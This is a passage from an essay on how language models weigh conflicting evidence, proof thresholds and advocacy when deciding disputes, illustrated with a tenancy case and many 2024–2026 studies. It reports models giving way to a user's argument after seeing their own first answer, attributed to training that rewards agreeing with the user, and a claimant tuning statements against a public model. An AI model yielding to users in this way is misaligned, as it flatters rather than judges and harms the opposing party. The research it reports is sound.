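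When two equally good sources conflict, a model may simply pick one. *ECon* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on 120 quiz-style questions, each with two short generated passages that supported different answers. Claude 3 Sonnet chose a side without a reasonable explanation 24% of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku 38% of the time. Both did this more often when they already favoured one of the answers. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found that newer models also gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence, even when the instructions offered "conflicting" as an answer.

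Models also need to notice the conflict. Cheng and colleagues generated pairs of passages, each stating four facts, and varied how many of the facts clashed. GPT-4 detected 98% of the conflicts when two facts clashed, but only 71% when one did. A model may therefore miss the conflict in a tenancy dispute where two long statements agree about everything except the date.

### Knowing which source is better, and using it

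A model can recognise that one source is more reliable and still ignore this when it decides. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) invented 500 disputes about matters such as who has custody of something or where it is. In one test, two sources disagreed, and trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's last eight reports and four of the other's. Zhang and colleagues asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which side it supported. They then swapped the records and asked again.

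A model that accepts the records as accurate should switch sides every time. In a dispute with two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, while one that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7.

The table gives results for seven of the 13 models on the main set of 300 disputes. The last three columns show how much each change shifted the model's choices, in percentage points.

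| Model | Identified the better source | Swapping the records | Separate instead of shared evidence | Changing the order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 | 44 |

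All seven models could identify the source with the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol always acted on that information. The sources' records barely affected Qwen3.5-27B's decisions, while the order of the text affected them a lot. An evaluator who only asked the models to assess the sources would have rated all seven models nearly perfect.

GPT-6 Sol sometimes takes shared evidence into account, despite its near-zero figure in the fourth column. In another comparison, replacing two speakers who relied on the same record with two who had separate records moved its choices by 42 points. In the main test, the sources' track records may already have determined its answer.

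Better instructions helped some models. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source just before the question, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to about 26 on Qwen3.5-27B. Organising those facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. These changes had little effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so instructions that work for one model may not work for another.

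Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found the same gap between checking and deciding in logic and science problems. Models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it often adopted that answer when it was presented as outside evidence. On some logic problems they did so at least 93% of the time. If an organisation has a model check each document and then decide the case, its decision may not reflect the results of those checks.

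### Copies that count as confirmation

Repetition was enough to overturn the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. When a table containing a social media claim appeared twice, the models came to prefer that claim to the government's version, even though both copies attributed it to the same user. When two different users supported the claim in a single table, the models still preferred the government's version. They seemed to respond to how often the claim appeared rather than how many people made it.

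Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not remove it. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79%.

Several paraphrases of one passage can sway a model more than several different passages. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models web passages that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The models changed their answers in 70% to 77% of cases when the passages were paraphrases of one another, and in 63% to 68% when they were different. Different passages worked better when there were only one or two, at least for Llama 3.1 70B. Repetition also had less effect when the model had first seen evidence on both sides, as it would in most disputes.

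Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage had most influenced its answer, then checked by removing the passages one at a time. The model named the right passage only 26% of the time. A reviewer who reads a model's explanation for accepting the tenant's account may therefore learn little about which statement most influenced the decision.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a situation closer to the neighbour's. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people. Each claim appeared either in one news report or in three identical reports from different outlets. In some runs, they added a note that the reports were reprints of a single story. The table shows how many claims each model accepted.

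| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copied reports as confirmation, even when a note identified them as copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account, but perhaps gave it too much weight. Three copies of a story should count as much as one report, yet the model accepted 64% of the claims when it had a single report and none when it had three that the note identified as copies. It may have treated the note as evidence that the story was false. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note.

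Newer models can do the arithmetic almost perfectly when they are given the numbers. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, models read six reports from two sources and were told how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of a report nearly as much weight as three independent reports.

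Shao and colleagues then told the models to count each source only once. This instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, but made them worse when the reports were independent. It also made Opus and Sol less accurate whenever the reports were not exact copies, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence. An office that added such an instruction to every case could ignore a neighbour who really saw the handover.

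When Shao and colleagues described the dependence between witnesses only in words, Opus matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. The other answers were not necessarily errors, since the exact probability relied on figures the models had not seen. But people who assess testimony never have those figures either, because nobody states the correlation between two witnesses in a real file.

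Models can also fail to account for dependence between sources, even when they are able to recognise it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) used real medical publications, which are much closer to a case file than an invented claim about a stranger is. One clinical trial often produces several papers, and a second paper on the same patients does not independently confirm the first.

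For each of three medical claims, Krishna and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 which of two further papers came from a separate trial. It answered correctly in all ten attempts per claim. But when it assessed the evidence in a separate request, it marked the paper from the original trial as independent support in all five attempts per claim. In two later cases, it made this mistake in four of five attempts, and in none after it was told to group the papers by trial. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but they show that it can affect a capable model reading real documents.

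The trials could be grouped by their registration numbers. Witnesses have nothing similar, and comparing the wording of their statements is an unreliable substitute. Metales and colleagues built a program that matched 92% of lightly edited news reprints to the original, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A neighbour who retells the tenant's story will also use different words. Asking the neighbour how they know is the dependable way to find out where the story came from. A model that receives a closed file can do this only if someone gives it a way to send questions.

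### The order of the evidence

Kawada and Kellis describe one way in which order could affect a model. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule keeps the earlier belief at full weight and adds the new evidence to it. In logarithms, the models they tested instead followed roughly this pattern:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + effect of the new evidence

Bayes' rule gives the log odds of a prior belief a weight, w, of 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured values of w from 0.20 to 0.65. If w is 0.4, a prior belief of 90% counts as only 71% when new evidence arrives. A decision-maker who discounted prior beliefs this way after every document would give the early documents less and less weight and the last one too much.

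Other experiments found the opposite tendency. Naphade's models were slightly more likely to keep their original answer if the evidence for it came first, by 3.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that models acting as jurors did not easily change their minds once they had read the background to a case. It compares this with a well-known claim, credited to Kalven, that about 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks. Zeisel rejected that claim in *A Jury Hoax* (1988), and it is unrelated to the 78% agreement between judges and juries.

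The clearest legal result concerns arguments rather than evidence. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges and reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some models consistently favoured one position in the order, while others were unstable. If an office always puts the landlord's papers before the tenant's, a consistent preference would help the same side in every case. The office could detect that preference by running each file in both orders.

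## Deciding whether a fact has been proved

With the neighbour's support, the probability that the tenant returned the keys by 31 May came to 0.77. A court has to either accept or reject this claim, so someone must decide how high the probability needs to be for the court to accept it.

### Where the threshold comes from

One way to set the threshold starts from the harm that mistakes do. A false positive means accepting a claim that is false, and a false negative means rejecting one that is true. Let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of these mistakes, and p the probability that the claim is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Accepting is therefore better when:

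(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold that it must exceed:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, p* is 0.5, which matches the ordinary civil standard. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, p* is 10/11, or about 0.91. This ratio echoes the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. The tenant's 0.77 is above the first threshold but below the second. It would pass as long as a false positive was less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false negative.

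The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) suggests a probability of 0.75 to 0.8 for "clear and convincing evidence", an intermediate US standard that courts apply, for example, when deciding whether to commit someone to hospital against their will. The tenant's case would be borderline under that standard. These figures are scholars' interpretations, and some courts refuse to define proof beyond reasonable doubt, even in words.

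A threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected number of mistakes. Any other threshold raises the expected total but can reduce the more harmful kind. In an asylum case, if wrongly refusing a refugee did ten times as much harm as wrongly accepting an applicant, the formula would give a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. Scholars disagree about whether the standard should vary with the stakes in this way, for instance by requiring stronger proof of murder than of petty theft.

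### Who loses when the evidence is balanced

If the probability is exactly 0.5 and the two mistakes are equally serious, the formula favours neither answer. The burden of proof then decides the case, against the tenant in the keys case but in favour of a veteran claiming benefits.

The burden of proof probably decides many close cases, not just exact ties at 0.5, because nobody can reliably tell 0.48 from 0.52. It matters even more under a demanding standard. Suppose the threshold were 0.91 and the probability that the keys came back on time were 0.77. A tenant who had to prove that they came back on time would lose, but so would a landlord who had to prove that they came back late, because the probability of that is only 0.23. At this threshold, whoever has the burden loses whenever the probability of timely return is between 0.09 and 0.91.

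Linna and Linna argue that an AI system must therefore be able to recognise when a fact is unproven. They think a system that guesses at facts the evidence is too weak to prove would undermine procedural justice, even if some of its guesses were right.

### When a claim has several parts

Suppose the lease releases the tenant only if they returned the keys by 31 May and gave a month's notice. On the evidence, each condition has a probability of 0.7, which passes the civil threshold of more than 0.5. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the claim as a whole is probably false even though the tenant has proved each part of it.

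| | Gave notice | Did not give notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Keys on time** | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| **Keys late** | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this problem in 1977. Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, replies that the law only requires each part to meet the standard, so there is no reason to multiply the probabilities. Lazic adds that the problem disappears if we compare odds, since (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) is about 5.4 in the tenant's favour. But 5.4 is 0.49 divided by 0.09, which is the chance that the tenant did both things divided by the chance that they did neither. It leaves out the 0.42 chance that they did only one, in which case they should also lose.

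The legal scholar Edward Cheng compares the tenant's account with each of the three alternatives separately, and at 0.49 it is more probable than any of them. Rafal Urbaniak objects that the landlord does not have to choose one alternative, and the chance that at least one part of the tenant's account is false is 0.51.

Others recommend judging the whole account against all the evidence at once. This helps when the parts are connected, but not when they are independent. If both findings depend on whether the neighbour is honest, they will tend to be true or false together, and the probability that both are true could be as high as 0.7.

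An organisation therefore has to choose whether to test each part of a claim separately or the claim as a whole. If it tests the parts separately, it will accept some claims that are more likely false than true. Testing the whole claim sets a higher standard for people who have more to prove. With five independent parts, each would need a probability of about 0.87 for the whole to reach 0.5. The organisation can use either test if the model reports a probability for each finding.

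### When the evidence is only a statistic

Cohen also described the gatecrasher paradox, in which only 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is 0.501, which passes the civil threshold. The organisers could therefore sue all 1,000 people and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid. Most people think the organisers should not win any of these cases.

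In a similar example, a bus hits a colour-blind pedestrian in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this example is modelled on a 1945 Massachusetts case, and that experiments have confirmed people's reluctance to rely on such figures.

Some scholars say the statistics are not really evidence about the defendant. They argue that the organisers could produce the same attendance figures against someone who paid, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Casey and Niblett's blurred number plate also gave a probability of 80%, but the camera had recorded the car in question, and a different car would probably have produced a different image. Christian Dahlman argues that, on plausible assumptions, the likelihood ratio for the attendance figures is well above 1.

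Another reply is that a party who offers only a statistic has probably not looked hard enough, so the court should lower the probability. This works for the bus case, where the pedestrian might have found a timetable or a damaged bumper, but not for the rodeo case, where there is no other evidence to find.

A third group of scholars looks at incentives. If spectators are liable just for attending, paying doesn't protect them, so they have less reason to pay. A few scholars accept the verdicts against the spectators, pointing out that eyewitnesses are often wrong and that courts might make fewer mistakes if they trusted statistics more.

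The paradox could easily arise in the keys case. If four in five tenants return their keys on time, the probability that a particular tenant did so is 0.8 before anyone gives evidence about that tenant. A tenant who offered no evidence would therefore pass the civil threshold.

### What a calibrated probability can settle

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that about 77% of claims given a probability of 0.77 are true. Without calibration, a threshold does not reliably limit errors to the intended rate. If a model gives 0.95 to claims that are true only 77% of the time, an office with a threshold of 0.91 will accept all of them and be wrong about 23% of them, although it intended to accept only claims with less than a 9% chance of being false.

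But calibration does not show that a model has used the evidence. A program that gave every rodeo spectator a 0.501 chance of not having paid would be perfectly calibrated. So would one that gave every tenant a 0.8 chance of having been on time, if four in five were. If removing the neighbour's statement hardly changes the probability, the model may be relying on what tenants usually do.

A calibrated probability also does not set the threshold, and a model left to choose one may apply a threshold nobody intended. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o could decline to answer multiple-choice questions, it was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence. By the formula above, this treats a wrong answer as about 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, a ratio that suits neither an ordinary civil claim nor a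 criminal charge.

Calibration can also break down when the evidence is misleading. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with a web page that supported the correct answer, one that contradicted it, both or neither. The table shows averages across the six models.

| Pages provided | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
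|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 points |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 5.7 points |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 45.6 points |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 8.4 points |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 16.8 points |

When both pages were present, reversing their order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes if the correct page came first and no if the incorrect page did, with near certainty both times. A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

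The newest of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, was much less sensitive to order, with a gap of under 4 points in both orders. But its gap was still 43.5 points when it was given only the incorrect page. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may do better. Even so, an office that measured calibration only on well-documented files could be badly wrong about files where one party supplied all the documents.

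Training can make a model's confidence follow the evidence more closely. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to match their confidence to how often they answered correctly with the evidence they had. This cut the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and the actual result) by up to 60% on medical diagnosis and on questions that require combining several facts. The method needs many examples with known answers, which tenancy disputes rarely provide.

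### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

Fact-checking most directly tests whether models will say that the evidence does not support a clear answer. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators gathered evidence from the web for each claim and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last verdict, which also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context, applies to only 6% to 8% of the claims.

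In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu tested models on 285 of these claims, including 150 labelled "conflicting". The models received the evidence the annotators had collected, so they could not miss one side through a failed search. They could return any of the four verdicts, but a panel of three models deciding by majority vote still called 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%) supported or refuted.

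Xu then tested four newer models individually. The table shows how often each gave a one-sided verdict when the annotators' label was "conflicting" or "not enough evidence".

| Model | Conflicting evidence | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% |
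| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% |

The main prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict, with instructions on when to use it, a warning not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly described the four verdicts, the models chose a side in about 60% of the conflicting cases.

The panel made the same kind of mistake on 6 of the 35 claims with too little evidence (17%), about as often as on claims with conflicting evidence. On a second, artificial set of claims, three of the four newer models chose a side more often when evidence was missing than when it conflicted. Models seem to have a general tendency to give a clear verdict when they should withhold one, although 35 claims are too few to compare the rates precisely.

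The panel's confidence was a poor guide to whether its verdict was correct, averaging 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when it correctly called a claim supported or refuted. No confidence threshold that Xu tried removed the mistakes without also removing many correct verdicts. The panel was 96% confident in rejecting the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, although the evidence included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for a long time.

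Two of the models could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. In a separate request, Xu showed the models the same evidence and asked whether it contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Both seldom reported a conflict for claims they had correctly called supported or refuted. The other two models failed a reliability check that Xu had set in advance. Because the question suggested there might be a conflict, the result does not prove that the models had detected it when they gave their verdicts.

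Asking a model to list the evidence on each side before deciding helped somewhat with conflicting claims but led to more errors on clear ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims fell from 29% to 18%, while the share of clear claims it wrongly called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%. Voting could also hide a conflict. In nearly half of the panel's mistakes, one model had declined to choose a side and the other two outvoted it.

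Xu warns that the labels themselves may be unreliable. Annotators of the original dataset agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but nobody has reported how well they agreed on the "conflicting" label. Xu planned an independent check but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled 20 claims. One labelled three claims "conflicting", and the other gave that label to two different claims. The percentages therefore measure how often models depart from the dataset's labels, and some of those departures may be reasonable, since many people would call the face mask claim false.

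A court also could not use the four verdicts as they stand. Conflicting evidence can still prove a fact, as the neighbour's statement does in the keys case at 0.77. If the evidence conflicts and falls short of the standard, the court has to find the fact unproven and apply the burden of proof. Wrongly calling the tenant's claim refuted would then not change the outcome, because the tenant owes the rent either way, but wrongly calling it supported would make the tenant win.

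### Declining to decide

A model that doesn't choose a side can call the fact unproven, or it can abstain and pass the case to a person. Calling the fact unproven still decides the matter, because the party with the burden of proof loses. Abstaining leaves the result open but takes time and money.

The same calculation can include referral to a person. Suppose each kind of mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.2, which includes any mistakes the person makes. Accepting the claim then has the lowest expected loss only if p is above 0.8, and rejecting it only if p is below 0.2. The tenant's case, at 0.77, would go to a person even though it meets the civil standard.

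This works only if the model is less confident in the cases it gets wrong. When Han and colleagues' models had seen only the incorrect page, they were no less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Keeping only the most confident quarter of those answers reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Selecting a similar share of answers with a score that combined confidence and a separate detector of likely mistakes gave accuracy 33 points higher than confidence alone. But Han and colleagues trained that detector separately for each arrangement of pages, using questions with known answers, and an office does not know in advance which of its files are misleading.

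Systems built to handle conflicting sources can be much better than basic ones at declining to answer when they should. In *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a basic system that searched for documents before answering declined in only 8.4% of the cases where it should have, while the system designed for conflict declined in 68.3%. The second system still answered in nearly a third of those cases.

Models also tend to choose an answer when none of the options is right, including on questions of law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) removed the correct holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions in a multiple-choice test about what courts had held. Six language models still picked a wrong holding on 38% to 86% of these questions. Demir also tested four models designed to return a probability for each option, and the most cautious of them picked a wrong holding on 30%. Accepting the best language model's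 answer only when one of these four models agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations.

Models can abstain too often as well as too rarely. In tests on mismatched material in different media, *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found that people declined to answer about 98% of the truly conflicting items, while no model declined more than 82%. But the models also declined too often when the evidence was sufficient.

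*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines 34 claims that a system using one small model wrongly labelled "not enough information" when the correct verdict was supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the model had all the evidence that the human annotators had relied on. It abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a clear verdict, but automatic safety rules changed it to "not enough information" because the model's answer did not meet their conditions.

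One of the 34 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model found the sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions and correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The safety rules changed this verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it. If a benefits office used such a system, a claimant with the burden of proof could lose this way even with all the necessary evidence on file.

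## Evidence and argument from parties with a stake

Even a system that read every file perfectly would depend on what the parties put in it, and the parties want to win. The tenant and the landlord choose which documents to send, how to word their statements and whom to ask for support. Either may also lie or forge evidence.

### Misleading with true evidence

A party can mislead without saying anything false. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives a numerical example that fits a claim for damage to a flat. Suppose the landlord and the tenant each collect ten quotes for repairing a kitchen, two for £900 and eight for £400, so each set averages £500. If the decision-maker asks each side for two quotes, the landlord will send the two for £900 and the tenant will send two for £400. Those four quotes average £650, although all of them are genuine and both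 sides were asked for the same number.

The bias disappears if each side must register its ten quotes in advance and leave a visible gap for any it withholds. The landlord then shows two quotes and the tenant eight, and those ten average £500. This works because the gaps show how rare the £900 quotes were. It also requires both sides to draw on similar evidence, which they often don't.

In theory, readers can protect themselves by treating silence as bad news for the silent party. Cao and Sun cite research suggesting that people are not sceptical enough to do this fully. It is also hard without knowing what evidence exists, as the keys case shows. Suppose the landlord has an email recording when the keys were returned. The landlord would produce it 90% of the time if it showed they were late, and never if it showed they were on time. If no email appears, the likelihood ratio in the tenant's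 favour is 1 / 0.1 = 10, which raises the probability of timely return from 0.77 to 0.97. But if there is only a 50% chance that the email exists, the ratio falls to about 1.8 and the probability rises only to 0.86. A closed file given to a model may not show whether there was an email.

### Open to persuasion, but not too open

Parties also argue about what the evidence and the law mean. A hearing is pointless if arguments never change the decision-maker's mind, but a decision-maker who sides with whoever argues best will decide against people who cannot afford a good lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* examined how models handle this tension.

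The researchers used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all with at least one dissenting judge. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments in total. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, ranging from small open-weight models to larger models from the companies that made the advocates. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, then named a winner. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if a judge ignored the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would win about half the time.

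None of the 20 did. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

The researchers also tested what happens when only one side argues. They asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then gave it GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had rejected. The model started afresh in one version and also saw its own first answer in the other. The table shows how often six of the models changed their decision.

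| Model | Starting afresh | Shown its first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% |

The first column resembles a dispute in which the landlord never replies. The second is closer to an appeal in which a claimant responds to the model's decision in the same conversation. The Claude models gave way much more often there, probably because their training rewards agreeing with the user. An organisation could avoid some of this by sending every appeal to a new session.

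A model can also seem hard to persuade because it can't tell a stronger argument from a weaker one. This was probably true of GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. When both sides argued, it was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill, but a single argument usually changed its decision. It was also the judge most affected by the order of the parties.

It is unclear whether advocacy mattered more than the merits, because these cases have no agreed right answer. The merits, or at least the models' view of them, did matter. The large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic significantly favoured one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, whoever was arguing. But that party had won in the real court in only 36% to 55% of those cases, depending on the model and its settings. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both graduates and the model judges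 rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, but only the model judges rated GPT-4o the worst, so the judges may have responded partly to qualities the graduates did not value.

The experiment provides less evidence about contested facts. Every judge received the facts as settled, and the advocates had instructions to be honest and faithful to them, whereas a real landlord might misrepresent them.

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a factual dispute. Models playing the plaintiff and the defendant presented and challenged evidence from real Chinese civil cases, and another model gave judgment. Each judgment was scored by how well it matched the real court's. In 30 cases, making the plaintiff a stronger advocate raised the average score from 5.47 to 5.82, while making the defendant stronger lowered it to 4.91. Removing the facts that the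 real court had established lowered it about as much, to 4.95. These are small differences for 30 cases, and the same model was both judge and grader.

### Emotional appeals

The war crimes experiment showed that sympathy influences human judges, and parties know this. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 invented US criminal cases, to test how models respond to a defendant's statement. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a practising lawyer checked them. Twenty models, playing jurors with different politics and backgrounds, decided the cases with and without a statement. In statements of about 15 sentences, defendants asked for sympathy, expressed remorse or justified what they had done.

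Verdicts ranged in severity from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crimes. The table shows how the statement changed the verdicts of five of the models.

| Model | Milder verdict | Harsher verdict | No change | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | 80% | −0.55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19% | 12% | 69% | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 82% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | 78% | +0.39 |
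| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | 70% | +0.59 |

For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Twelve laypeople who judged 25 of the cases reacted similarly, with 13% of their verdicts becoming milder and 17% harsher. Both the people and the models sometimes took remorse as an admission of guilt.

Sharing a background with the defendant predicted a juror's leniency more consistently than emotion or remorse did. One GPT-5 mini juror wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant". A shared background is a poor reason to believe someone, but the prompt had given the model that identity. A benefits office would have no reason to assign its model an identity, so the model might not show the same favouritism.

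The statements also mix emotion with new factual claims. In one case, a woman who fatally stabbed her partner tells the jury that "he came at me with a bottle". A juror who then acquits her may have pitied her, or may have believed her and accepted that she acted in self-defence. The case is invented, so there is no truth about the bottle to compare the verdict with. JuryBench therefore measures how much statements change models' verdicts, but not whether they make those verdicts more accurate.

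In a real trial, the prosecutor would ask where the bottle went. JuryBench replaces testimony and cross-examination with a single speech. It lists this as a limitation, and also notes that nobody challenges the credibility of other evidence. A model that is barely influenced by a speech might still respond strongly to a good question, or it might fail to see why the answer matters.

Generative AI also gives parties new ways to appeal to a judge. In Arizona, the sister of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a road rage incident, made an AI likeness of him that addressed the judge at sentencing. The video was a victim impact statement, which tells the judge how a crime has affected people, not evidence of how Pelkey died. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that an appeals court later found that the video carried "undue emotional weight".

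### Three chatbots on a jury

A mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025 did include live witnesses. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) recounts that law students played the lawyers, the victim and the defendant, and software transcribed their words for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The defendant, a Black 17-year-old, stood near a white student while someone else demanded money. The prosecutor said the defendant had stepped away from the wall and boxed the victim in. On the stand, the defendant denied approaching the victim and said he had been unaware that a robbery was taking place.

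ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit because the evidence did not prove that the defendant shared the robber's intent. In the real case behind the exercise, the judge convicted the defendant and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

This was a demonstration rather than a measurement, because it was a single trial, nobody knows whether the acquittal was right, and the real judge heard different witnesses. The chatbots may also have misunderstood the standard of proof. Some reported being undecided with a confidence of about 0.55, but as the philosopher Matthew Kotzen pointed out, someone only 55% sure of guilt should vote not guilty.

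Their unanimity is also weak evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss factual questions until they agreed. Judges who started in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Requiring agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. Mixed panels of seven judges, which didn't have to agree, became more accurate after discussion.

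### Do opposing advocates help a judge find the truth?

One argument for adversarial trials is that each side will expose the other's errors. AI safety researchers have proposed a similar method for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models debate a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

Carro and colleagues tested this with little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human judges picked the correct statement out of two 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% of the time afterwards. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading both sides therefore seems to have helped judges more than being able to question one side.

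The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance. When told to hold a false belief about the subject, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by contrast, model judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

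The questions in these experiments concern public facts, which a judge may partly know already, whereas a judge would not know when a tenant returned the keys. Carro and colleagues note that earlier experiments found a benefit when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The landlord and tenant also know things the judge does not, but they can withhold what they know or make things up.

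Advocates may also adapt to the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), model debaters debating subjective questions tended to favour positions that matched the judge's. Lawyers also adapt to judges, but they cannot test an argument on the judge beforehand. If an organisation decides every claim with a publicly available model, a claimant could draft ten versions of a statement, test each on that model and submit the one it rates most credible, and nothing in that statement would show that the others existed.

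### Forged documents and synthetic recordings

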